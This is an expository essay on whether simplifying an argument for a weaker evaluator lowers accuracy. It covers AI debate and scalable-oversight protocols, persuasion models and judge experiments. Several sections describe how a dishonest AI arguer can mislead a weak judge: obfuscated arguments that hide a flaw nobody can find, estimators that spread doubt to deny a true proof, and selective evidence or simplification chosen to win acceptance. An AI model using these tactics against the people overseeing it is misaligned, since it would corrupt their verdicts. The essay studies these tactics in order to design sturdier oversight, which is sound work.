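# Does simplifying an argument for a weaker evaluator cost accuracy?

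## What simplifying, weakness and accuracy mean here

People often have to judge claims they could not have worked out themselves. For example, a juror may have to assess a forensic accountant's testimony, or a manager may have to approve code that an AI system wrote. One party argues for a claim, and a judge with less time, knowledge or reasoning ability decides whether to accept it. The arguer usually simplifies the argument, and it is not obvious whether this makes the judge's verdicts more or less accurate.

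Suppose a town wants to send a parade of 200 people over a narrow old bridge, and an engineer has a correct ten-step argument that the bridge is unsafe for them. It starts with the sideways push of each footstep, then explains how people on a swaying deck begin to walk in time with the sway, and ends with the frequency at which this deck swings. A councillor has a wrong argument with three steps: inspectors once stacked 20 tonnes of sandbags on the bridge, 200 people weigh about 14 tonnes, so the bridge will hold them. The mayor has five minutes, so the engineer cuts the ten steps to three: walking crowds make bridges sway, this bridge sways easily, so keep the parade off it. One of the seven lost steps answered the sandbag argument by explaining why holding a still load is little evidence that a bridge can hold a load that pushes in rhythm. The mayor now compares two arguments of equal length,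 one of which has numbers in it, and could reasonably pick the wrong one. Three steps might have been enough if the engineer had kept the step about still loads and dropped another.

Much of the evidence on such cases comes from research on scalable oversight, meaning methods by which weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) made an early and influential proposal called debate, a zero-sum game in which two models each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper left for experiments to test.

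In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question the model before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used consultancy as its baseline, with a single expert arguing for the correct answer half the time. In a critique, a second model states whether an answer is wrong and where. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses an arrangement somewhere between critique and full debate, in which a weak judge sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument about that answer.

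### Four things people call simplifying

The engineer omitted steps, and could also have omitted qualifications such as "unless the marchers break step". Rewording keeps every step but changes the language, so that "resonance" becomes "swinging in time". It has its own risk, the easiness effect, in which lay readers believe plainly worded science more and feel more confident in their own judgment of it. An arguer can also expand the argument by breaking each inference into smaller ones, or leave the argument unchanged and direct the judge to the one step in dispute.

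For some judges, the only kind of simplifying that works is expanding the argument. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within a day it had passed several mechanical checkers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A checker of this kind cannot use insight to fill gaps, so it needs every step, but it can process a very large number of them. Human mathematicians find the same text almost unreadable, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

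The later versions of the proof show that length is a poor measure of readability. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists a rewriting in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein also offers a 265-page draft guide in ordinary mathematical prose. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so a reader who relies on the guide alone has to take them on trust.

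Directing works differently, by narrowing the dispute to a single step the judge can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. A judge who doesn't know what a "free functor" is may still see that a conclusion about free functors follows from premises both sides accept. The objector can't move on to another lemma after losing this one, because they claimed at the outset that it was the *first* flaw.

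Unlike omitted steps, unread steps remain available for an opponent to attack. That protects the judge only if the opponent can find the flaw. Irving and colleagues also expected readers to feel uneasy about the procedure, since nobody had shown that people are good at checking inferences full of words they do not understand.

### What the judge lacks

Evaluators can be weak in different ways, and a remedy for one weakness can make another worse. The mayor was short of time. Another mayor might have the whole afternoon but know nothing about vibration. A third might have the afternoon and a textbook but still lose track of the argument by step six.

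The mayor in a hurry needs a shorter argument, which can omit steps or point to the disputed one, but the mayor who lacks knowledge needs familiar words and more background, which cutting tends to remove. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this, using language models as both arguers and judges. In one group of tasks, the arguers could read an article that the judge could not see. Judges of every strength did best when they were given the article directly, with no debate or consultant. If the judge lacks only information and has time to read, providing the full source seems to work better than having someone argue from extracts.

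A judge who reasons poorly gains most from small steps, but small steps can make an argument too long to follow all at once. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements judged by a person who can follow only three at a time. In theory, checking a few statements at a time can still be enough, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by watching for illegal moves and reading the final score. They suspected that real people would make more mistakes when they could see so little of the debate at once.

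Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put these trade-offs into a formula. They model the chance that a person carries out a check correctly as

$$c = f(e,\xi)\,e^{-\ell/r(\xi)}$$

where $e$ is the effort spent on the check, $\xi$ the person's expertise and $\ell$ the cognitive load, roughly how much the person must read and keep in mind. Both $f$ and $r$ rise with expertise, and $f$ rises with effort too. Splitting one big check into several small ones lowers the load of each. It also divides the available effort, and it gives a true claim more occasions on which to fail by accident.

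In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, a person checking the product of two matrices wants to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time. Multiplying the matrices out in a single check misses the first target, because false acceptances are only guaranteed to stay below 6.2% under the model. Five small randomised checks with the same total effort meet both targets, with false acceptances below 3.3% and at least 91% of right products accepted. If the assumed load of the single check is halved, it also meets both targets, and the corresponding figures are 3.4% and 96.6%. Greater expertise can have the same effect, because it reduces the penalty for load. Zhang and colleagues assumed these loads and did not measure them on people, so the example shows that the better method can depend on the judge, but not at what point it changes for any actual reader.

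The distinction between weaknesses also matters when interpreting experiments. AI systems were worse than people at most tasks in 2018, so Irving and colleagues proposed substituting greater knowledge for better reasoning by giving the arguers information that the judge could not see. Many later experiments did the same. When Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic with nothing hidden from the judge, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. A result from judges who lacked a document is therefore rather weak evidence about judges who have the document but cannot follow it.

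### Convincing the judge and informing the judge

Simplifying an argument can lead judges to accept it more often and still make their verdicts less accurate. Imagine 100 claims, 50 true and 50 false, each with an argument in its favour. One judge reads the full arguments, and comparable judges each read one of two shortened versions. Judge accuracy is the share of claims that a judge correctly accepts as true or rejects as false.

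| What the judge reads | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Judge accuracy | Discriminability ($d'$) | Threshold ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full arguments | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| First short version | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Second short version | 40 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 82% | 1.84 | 0.08 |

The first short version is the most convincing, with 75 acceptances, compared with 55 for the full arguments and 48 for the second short version. An arguer rewarded for every acceptance would therefore choose the first, even though it leads to the worst verdicts and the second leads to the best.

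The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments. The theory assumes that each argument leaves the judge with some impression of support, stronger on average for true claims, and that the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. Discriminability is the distance between the curves. The acceptance threshold is the level of support above which the judge says yes. If $H$ is the share of true claims accepted and $F$ the share of false ones, then

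$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve. A negative $c$ means a lenient judge.

If the first short version had only made the judge more lenient, the judge would have accepted about 23 false claims along with the 45 true ones, for an accuracy of 72%. It actually accepted 30 false claims. So roughly three of the ten lost points come from leniency and the other seven from a reduced ability to tell good arguments from bad. Telling this judge to be stricter would not restore that ability. Even with the best possible threshold, a discriminability of 1.03 allows an accuracy of only about 70%.

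In practice the threshold can move with little change in discriminability. For *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers asked language models whether texts were AI-written and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. The threshold moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where the models did not give nearly the same answer every time, and discriminability moved reliably in three of them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI judges that had to check answers against images. Adding a plausible explanation to an unchanged answer lowered the rate at which the judges rejected wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers but did not clearly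 change their average discriminability.

Consultancy can be even worse. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Taken at face value, that result implies a discriminability of about zero.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of claims. If the acceptance rates stay as in the table but 90 of the 100 claims are true, the full arguments give 79% accuracy and the second short version about 80%. The first short version, which damaged the judge's discrimination, has the highest accuracy of the three, at 85%. Accepting every claim unread would give 90%. The best threshold also varies with the mix. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) bases it on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is, and so treats over-reliance on AI as a threshold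 too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. A single accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence about a simplified argument. The two acceptance rates are much more informative, and some recent work on human users, such as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), reports them separately.

### Whose accuracy falls

Simplifying can reduce the accuracy of both the judge's verdict and the arguer's own answer. A model trained to write answers that a weaker checker can verify may give fewer correct answers, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax.

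The accuracy of the judge's verdicts can rise while the accuracy of the model's answers falls. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the judge reads its full arguments, with the acceptance rates from the table. The judge accepts 64 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 78% of its verdicts are correct. Now suppose training makes the model write like the second short version, and this reduces the number of questions it gets right to 70. The judge accepts 56 right answers and about 5 wrong ones. Verdict accuracy rises to 81%, but the user gets eight fewer right answers. That could still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does great harm, but someone who looked only at the verdicts would not notice the loss of right answers.

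Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that a model might need more capacity to win a debate than to know the answer, in which case it would be weaker than a model trained without debate. Part of their reply was that people may not want answers that nobody can explain to them.

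## Models of a listener who can hear only part of the case

The engineer's shortened case was weak because the mayor could not tell what it had left out. Economists study this problem with models in which a listener must judge a case but can take in only part of what an interested arguer knows. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, analysed an example small enough to work out by hand. The listener perfectly understands every fact presented, so all the errors come from omission rather than from hard words or poor reasoning.

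### Five facts, two of them shown

Suppose five inspectors have each reported on the same bridge. Each report either favours opening it or opposes it, and opening is right if at least three are favourable. A contractor has read all five reports and wants the bridge opened whatever they contain. The judge has read none and has time to read only two. The contractor can withhold a report but can't forge one. The reports can combine in $2^5 = 32$ equally likely states. Ten states have exactly two favourable reports, ten have exactly three, and the claim that opening is right is true in 16 of the 32.

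The obvious rule is to accept the claim whenever the contractor shows two favourable reports. This rule accepts every true claim, but it also accepts every false claim with exactly two favourable reports, which makes 10 errors. The judge can't tell these false claims from true ones, because a contractor with three favourable reports also shows only two.

Under a stricter rule, the judge accepts only neighbouring reports (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5). The judge then makes five errors, accepting four false claims and rejecting one true claim, the one in which only reports 1, 3 and 5 are favourable.

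Now suppose reports 1 to 3 come from county inspectors and reports 4 and 5 from an insurer's inspectors, and the judge accepts a claim only when shown two favourable reports from the same group. Any three favourable reports include two from the same group, so every true claim still passes. Of the ten false claims with two favourable reports, only four pass: those with 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. The judge's accuracy rises from 69% to 88%, although the judge reads no more than before.

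The group rule works because it is easier to satisfy with three good reports than with two. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) applies this kind of model to AI safety and builds on the same idea. The side that is right will usually have more arguments to choose from, so a judge can set a task that tests how many each side has.

No rule for two reports makes fewer than four errors. Suppose the judge is willing to accept $k$ different pairs. Each pair causes one false acceptance, in the state where only those two reports are favourable. Each pair also appears in just three of the ten states with exactly three favourable reports, so at least $10 - 3k$ of those true claims contain no acceptable pair. The total is therefore at least

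$$k + \max(0,\; 10 - 3k),$$

which is 4 when $k$ is 3 or 4 and larger otherwise. Accepting some pairs only part of the time doesn't help either, as Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, proved for a whole class of such problems.

Similar counting gives the number of errors for cases of other lengths. With the best rule for each length, the judge makes 16 errors after seeing no reports, 10 after one, 4 after two and none after three. Cutting a case from five favourable reports to three adds no errors, because three are enough to prove the claim.

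### When a true case looks like a false one

A general condition lies behind these counts. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, called it the L-principle, and they gave it a more general form in 2006. Take a state $x$ in which the claim is true, and a set $T$ of states in which it is false. Suppose that everything the arguer could show in $x$ could also be shown in at least one state in $T$. If $\mu$ is the probability that the judge decides wrongly in a given state, then

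$$\mu_x + \sum_{t \in T} \mu_t \ge 1 .$$

In state $x$, the arguer presents whatever is most likely to succeed. If it succeeds with probability $a$, the judge wrongly rejects with probability $1-a$. In some false state the arguer can present exactly the same thing, so the judge wrongly accepts with probability at least $a$. The two error probabilities therefore add up to at least one.

If reports 1, 2 and 3 are favourable, the contractor can show 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Each pair could also come from a different false case in which only those two reports are favourable, so no single false case has to resemble the true one in every respect. The judge must either reject the true claim or accept at least one of the false ones, and reading the same two reports more carefully won't change that.

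A listener can safely accept a shortened case when it includes something that no false case could include. The engineer kept three steps that someone with no good answer to the sandbag test could also have offered. This suggests keeping the parts that someone who is wrong couldn't produce, which may not be the most impressive ones.

### Letting an opponent reply

Suppose the contractor now has an opponent who has also read all five reports and wants the bridge closed. The judge still has time for two reports, so each side may show one. Glazer and Rubinstein found that the best possible rule leads to five errors if both sides choose at the same time, and three if the opponent replies after seeing the contractor's choice.

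In their three-error rule, only certain unfavourable reports count as an answer. The opponent can answer report 1 only with report 2, report 2 with 3 or 5, report 3 with 4, report 4 with 2 or 5, and report 5 with 1 or 4. Suppose the contractor shows a favourable report 2 and the opponent can't produce an unfavourable 3 or 5. The judge can infer that 2, 3 and 5 are all favourable, which proves the claim. A contractor speaking alone can establish only two such facts.

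When both sides choose at once, the opponent has to guess which report to answer. In ten of the states, neither side has a report that is sure to win, and the result under the best rule is a coin toss. That gives five expected errors, one more than the contractor alone would cause under the group rule, so adding an opponent does not always make the judge more accurate.

| Procedure | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Errors in 32 states |
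|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone, any two reports | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Contractor alone, neighbouring reports | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Contractor alone, two reports from one group | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both sides at once, best rule | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Opponent replies, best rule | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Opponent replies from the same group | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The number of errors also depends heavily on which reports count as an answer. If any unfavourable report counted, the contractor would win only when all five were favourable, and the judge would make 15 errors. The best rules therefore treat some replies as stronger than others, even though all the reports carry equal weight. In the three-error rule, neither report 1 nor report 3 answers the other, so whichever comes first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule has this odd feature.

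They suspected that people already argue this way, and asked students in Tel Aviv to pick replies. In one question, the opponent had shown that education had worsened in Bangkok, and the student could cite an improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of 38 students chose Manila, the city nearest to Bangkok. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. Distance doesn't affect the strength of the evidence, but citing a faraway city may suggest that the speaker had no closer example. These were small informal surveys, and they show which replies people expect to work but don't test whether judges who reason this way are more accurate.

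The three-error rule is also hard to put into words. A more natural rule, requiring the opponent to answer a county report with a county report and an insurer's report with an insurer's, leads to seven errors, six of them true claims rejected. When only the contractor speaks, a rule based on the same two groups leads to four. So a reply improves accuracy in this example only if the judge can follow a rule that looks arbitrary, and it seems doubtful that a hurried mayor would.

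Glazer and Rubinstein mention a way to remove every error if the contractor may call reports favourable without showing them. The contractor names three reports as favourable, and the opponent wins by showing that one of them isn't, so the judge reads at most one report. This method is close to the cross-examination that computer scientists study. It relies heavily on the opponent. If the opponent independently overlooks each false claim more than about a third of the time, the judge makes more errors than with the contractor alone under the group rule.

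Opponents can also attack a case by suggesting that it leaves something out. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled a court in which each side may question the other to show that it withheld evidence. Without safeguards, this questioning made the court's decisions worse.

### Dropping the assumptions

The exact counts assume that all 32 states are equally likely, but the group rule is at least as good as the any-two rule whatever the probabilities, because it fails in only four of the ten states where the any-two rule fails and nowhere else. However, it may not remain the best rule if one kind of error is worse than the other. If accepting a false claim is three times as bad as rejecting a true one, the judge does better to accept the claim only when shown reports 1 and 2 together or 3 and 4 together, even though this means rejecting a true claim in four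 states. The L-principle holds for any probabilities.

It matters much more whether the arguer knows the rule, so a judge who wants to use a rule like the group rule has to announce it. If contractors didn't know the rule and showed two favourable reports at random, the judge would make 13.6 errors on average under the group rule, because many contractors with a true claim would happen to pick one report from each group. The any-two rule would still lead to 10 errors, and no other rule would do better.

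Glazer and Rubinstein proved in 2006 that, for any optimal rule the judge announces, the arguer has a best strategy that makes it sensible for the judge to keep to the rule after seeing the evidence rather than abandon it. The result holds when there are finitely many states and the judge can only accept or reject.

The result fails with three possible decisions. Suppose applicants with a strong case hold only certificate A, while those with a weaker case hold both A and B. The judge wants to give the first group a full grant and the second a partial one. Refusing everyone who shows only A would push the weaker applicants to reveal B. But then anyone who shows only A must have a strong case, and the judge would rather give them the full grant. Without a binding promise to refuse, the weaker applicants can foresee this and hide B. Promises can also matter when the arguer partly wants to inform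 the judge. In the model of *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022), even a slight wish to persuade can cause a large loss of information if the judge can't commit to a rule.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a case in which the arguer can lie but the judge can check one fact. In one of their examples there are three facts, and the claim is true if at least two are favourable. The arguer names two facts as favourable, and the judge checks one of them at random. True claims always pass, while an arguer with only one favourable fact passes half the time. This rule makes an expected 1.5 errors across the eight possible combinations of facts, compared with two for the best rule without randomness. Random checks help here because the arguer can't predict which fact the judge will check.

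The judge in all these models also knows what the arguer wants and how much evidence there is. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, dropped both assumptions and found that the judge's safest policy is a quota rule, which fixes in advance how often the judge makes each decision. An arguer who can't raise the total number of acceptances has less reason to slant the evidence.

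### How real judges handle selected evidence

The 2004 and 2006 papers both include an example in which an arguer claims an above-average record over two tasks but can prove the result of only one. Each result runs from 0 to 1, and the claim is true if the two add up to at least 1. A judge who takes the evidence at face value accepts any result above a half and is wrong a quarter of the time. Since the arguer will show the better result, the judge should demand at least two thirds, which lowers the error rate to a sixth.

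Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested a version of this on 540 students. An arguer held two cards numbered 1 to 9, made a claim about both, and wanted the judge to accept the hand. In one condition, a hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. Judges who saw neither card were right 52% of the time, slightly less than the 56% they would have scored by rejecting every hand. Judges were right 77% of the time when the arguer chose one card to reveal, and 78% of the time when the judge chose the card. The theoretical best was 81% in both cases.

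These judges came close to the optimum without being taught a rule, and who chose the card made no significant difference. They still gave too much credit to middling evidence. In theory they should have demanded at least a 7 when the arguer chose, but they accepted a 6 more than 40% of the time when it came with a claim to a good hand.

A choice between two cards leaves little room for selection. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students that varied how much room arguers had to select. Arguers knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it. Each ball carried a letter from A to D, and As were much more common in the red urn. Arguers could show the judge at most one ball in some conditions and at most three in others, and they earned more when the judge was more confident that the urn was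 red. The table gives the correlation between the urn's true colour and the judge's guess.

| Balls the arguer may show | No extra balls to choose from | Chosen from 10 | Chosen from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Three | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Letting the arguer show three balls instead of one made the judge much better informed when the arguer had ten to choose from, but did not help at all when there were fifty, since even a yellow urn will usually yield three As in fifty draws. The judges knew how many balls the arguer had seen and were more sceptical when the number was larger. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% when the arguer had picked it from fifty. They were still too optimistic on average in every condition.

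When arguers chose three balls from fifty, about 17% of them made the judges' task easier by showing their best balls when the urn was red but holding back when it was yellow, against their own interest. An AI system trained purely to win acceptance would not hold back, so these figures may understate how poorly a judge would do with evidence selected by such a system.

A judge's suspicion can also hurt an honest arguer. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) modelled why a weak argument for a claim can make people believe it less. If a judge expects the arguer to lead with the strongest evidence, a weak opening implies that nothing better exists. The researchers' experiment supported this account over the alternatives they tested. A correct arguer who simplifies by keeping the easiest point instead of the strongest may therefore persuade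 the judge less than the evidence warrants.

All of these models treat a case as a set of separate facts, each of which counts for something without the others. That assumption fits inspection reports or testimony fairly well, but it fits a mathematical proof or a long calculation badly, because one false step can leave the conclusion unsupported even if every other step is sound.

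## Proof systems in which the judge reads a small part of a long argument

A million-step calculation can contain a single wrong step, and a judge who reads a hundred steps at random will almost certainly miss it. Shortening the calculation doesn't help, because nobody can check the steps that were left out. Computer scientists have found ways to keep the argument at full length while the judge reads very little of it. The simplest is to let an opponent choose what the judge reads.

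### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, one side writes out a full argument and the other names a single step for the judge to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much the judge has to read. It treats the argument as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

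Suppose the engineer uses a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, or about a million, to simulate the bridge under a marching crowd. The circuit outputs 0 if the bridge is unsafe and 1 if it is safe. The engineer says it outputs 0, the contractor says it outputs 1, and the mayor can't run it.

1. The engineer writes down the output of every gate.
2. The contractor either accepts the result or names one gate whose written output doesn't follow from its two inputs.
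3. The mayor looks up that gate, reads its output and inputs, and checks them against the rule for that kind of gate. If they don't fit, the contractor wins. Otherwise the engineer wins.

The contractor can also win by pointing out that the last gate says 1, which contradicts the engineer's own claim.

If the circuit outputs 0, the engineer can fill in every gate correctly, and the contractor will have no faulty gate to name. If it outputs 1, an engineer who writes 0 at the end must have made a mistake somewhere, because correct inputs and correctly computed gates would have given 1.

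It takes 20 bits to say which of the $2^{20}$ gates is in dispute, and three more to give its output and two inputs, so the mayor reads 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the smallest number of bits that a judge must read the debate query complexity (DQC) of a question $f$. Their general bound, for a circuit $C_f$ that answers the question, is

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2(\text{size}(C_f)) + 3 .$$

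Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit. A simulation about a thousand times longer, with $2^{30}$ gates, would need 33.

They also analysed a game in which nobody writes out the whole calculation. The two sides start at the last gate and work back towards the data. If the last gate is an AND gate and the engineer says it outputs 0, the engineer must point to an input that is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, the contractor, who thinks the gate outputs 1, must point to an input that is 1. Eventually they reach a piece of raw data, which the mayor reads. The mayor reads one bit for each layer of the circuit plus one for the data. A circuit with a million gates in 20 layers requires 21 bits, but one with the same number of gates in 1,000 layers requires 1,001, compared with 23 under cross-examination. Writing everything out can therefore save the judge a lot of reading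 when the reasoning has many layers.

Irving and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, no matter how long it takes. One example is working out who wins from a given position in Hex on a very large board. But the judge in the 2018 proof may still have a fair amount of work to do at the end of the debate.

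The new theorem shows that for any such problem with an input of $n$ bits, the judge needs to read only a fixed multiple of $\log n$ bits. This is true only of problems in the class. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows a fixed sheet of hints for each input length.) The proof uses cross-examination to check the judging too. After an ordinary debate, one side writes out the whole calculation that the judge would have performed on the transcript, and the other side names a faulty step in it.

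Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a million-bit input, for which they say the judge needs only about 20 queries, however hard the problem. But 20 is the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of the input. The upper bound depends on how much computation the judging would have taken. If it would have taken $n^2$ gates, the bound is still only 43 bits.

The theorem assumes that both sides are all-powerful, so they never miss a faulty gate, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The second assumption matters because so few bits decide the outcome. If the mayor has a 1% chance of misreading each bit, the chance of misreading at least one of 23 bits is about 21%. Misreading the gate's number would lead the mayor to check a different gate, which is probably correct, and a lying engineer would win. Reading each bit three times and going with the majority would take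 little extra work and reduce the chance of an error to below 1%, provided that the errors are independent. Rereading would not help if the mayor misunderstands what an AND gate does.

The two sides must also agree on the circuit beforehand. Cross-examination can establish what the simulation outputs, but not whether it models the bridge well.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real opponents have limited computing power. A dishonest arguer can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument known to contain a flaw that neither side can efficiently locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example about prime numbers from the researcher Beth Barnes.

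For example, suppose an arguer claims that 8,051 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor other than 1 that is no larger than its square root, so the arguer makes three subclaims: 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. An opponent with a calculator soon finds that 8,051 is 83 × 97 and challenges the third subclaim.

Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large random primes. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer, so the opponent can't tell which range contains a factor, but can still be sure that the arguer is wrong. By Fermat's little theorem, if 8,051 were prime, dividing $2^{8050}$ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 2,274, which proves that 8,051 isn't prime without revealing a factor. A refinement of this method, the Miller–Rabin test, works quickly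 on numbers with hundreds of digits.

The honest opponent can therefore say only that one of the ranges contains a factor. The liar wins if the judge requires the opponent to name the faulty step, but if the judge accepts a general complaint, any opponent can defeat a correct argument by making one. The opponent could guess, but if the arguer splits each claim into ten subclaims and does this six times over, guessing every time has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation also arose without prompting in Barnes's earlier experiments.

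In this example the opponent could escape by writing out the remainder calculation and inviting the liar to find a fault in it. An earlier protocol by three of the same researchers generally requires an arguer to do this, writing out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, the arguer would have to document how and why every part of the code works. This requirement prevents obfuscation, but arguers lose the convenience of spelling out only the part in dispute.

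### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. The arguer becomes the prover, and the opponent becomes the estimator, who can express doubt without saying exactly where the mistake is.

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
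3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge directly.

In each round, the prover takes points from the estimator by correctly predicting the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities, and it takes more points for a larger error.

Suppose the prover splits the 600-digit problem into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains the smaller factor, and neither side knows which. Each subclaim is that one range does not contain the factor, so exactly one subclaim is false, and the estimator assigns each a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to pick one subclaim and will probably pick a true one, so the estimate will be only ten points too low. If the prover splits that range into ten as well, the error shrinks to about one point.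 The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, and the estimator doesn't need to find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable estimator always exists. On average over the questions, the prover can't distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, and the estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. Their construction uses the true answers at every stage, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find such an estimator another way.

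A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose a proof has twelve steps, all correct and all necessary. The estimator says that exactly one step is wrong and gives each about an 8% chance of being wrong. This is enough to deny the conclusion, but the prover can't show an error of more than about eight percentage points on any step.

The trick works less well when a claim rests on accumulated evidence. Suppose the claim is that most of twelve studies found that a drug works, and eight of them did. To deny it, the estimator must say that at least two of the eight are wrong, so its doubt about each must average at least 25%. This gives the honest prover a much larger error to attack.

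The researchers measure this difference with a number $\rho$. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. For the twelve studies $\rho$ is 4, and for the twelve-step proof it is 12. With six levels of subclaims, trainers would have to run on the order of $\rho^6$ debates before they could learn much from the results, which is about 4,000 debates for arguments like the twelve studies and three million for arguments like the proof. Even twelve subclaims at a time may be too many, because the bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each added subclaim.

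An honest prover needs a stable argument and must know the answer to every subclaim that could come up. Neither condition is needed to stop a dishonest prover, so if they fail, the judge errs by rejecting true claims rather than by accepting false ones. The prover's average reward would also fall below a known threshold, so the trainers could tell that something was wrong.

These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so a single verdict can still be wrong. They also assume that training finds the prover's best strategy against an estimator that adapts to it. Three researchers found an error in the original theorem's definition of stability and corrected it for the July 2026 version.

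### Questioning a single arguer

Both kinds of debate need a capable opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this requires two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and that people may not be able to count on either condition. They propose a single arguer and a judge who asks random questions. The method is "doubly efficient", meaning that the arguer can do its part in reasonable time and the judge does far less work than the original task would take.

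A judge who asks random questions is likely to catch a single wrong step only if it shows up in many places, so the arguer first has to encode the calculation. One way is to treat a list of $k$ numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and write down the polynomial's value at $4k$ points. The polynomials for two different lists have the same value at fewer than $k$ of those points, so changing even one number changes more than three quarters of the encoded text. A judge who looks at a few random positions is then very likely to notice the change.

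Encoding can't do the same for human judgment. If a calculation depends on whether a person would call each clause of a contract fair, the judge has to ask the person. If any one of those answers could change the result, the judge has to check them all, so no method of this kind can work for every calculation.

Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust calculations, whose result stays the same even if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong. If an arguer's conclusion is false, more than that share of the answers behind it must be false, and the judge can find one by checking a random sample. After $t$ checks, the chance that the judge has missed every false answer is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it rises quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

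| Share of wrong answers the result can withstand | Checks for a 5% chance of missing them all | Checks for a chance of about one in two trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 9 | 77 |
| 10% | 29 | 270 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,828 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 28,405 |

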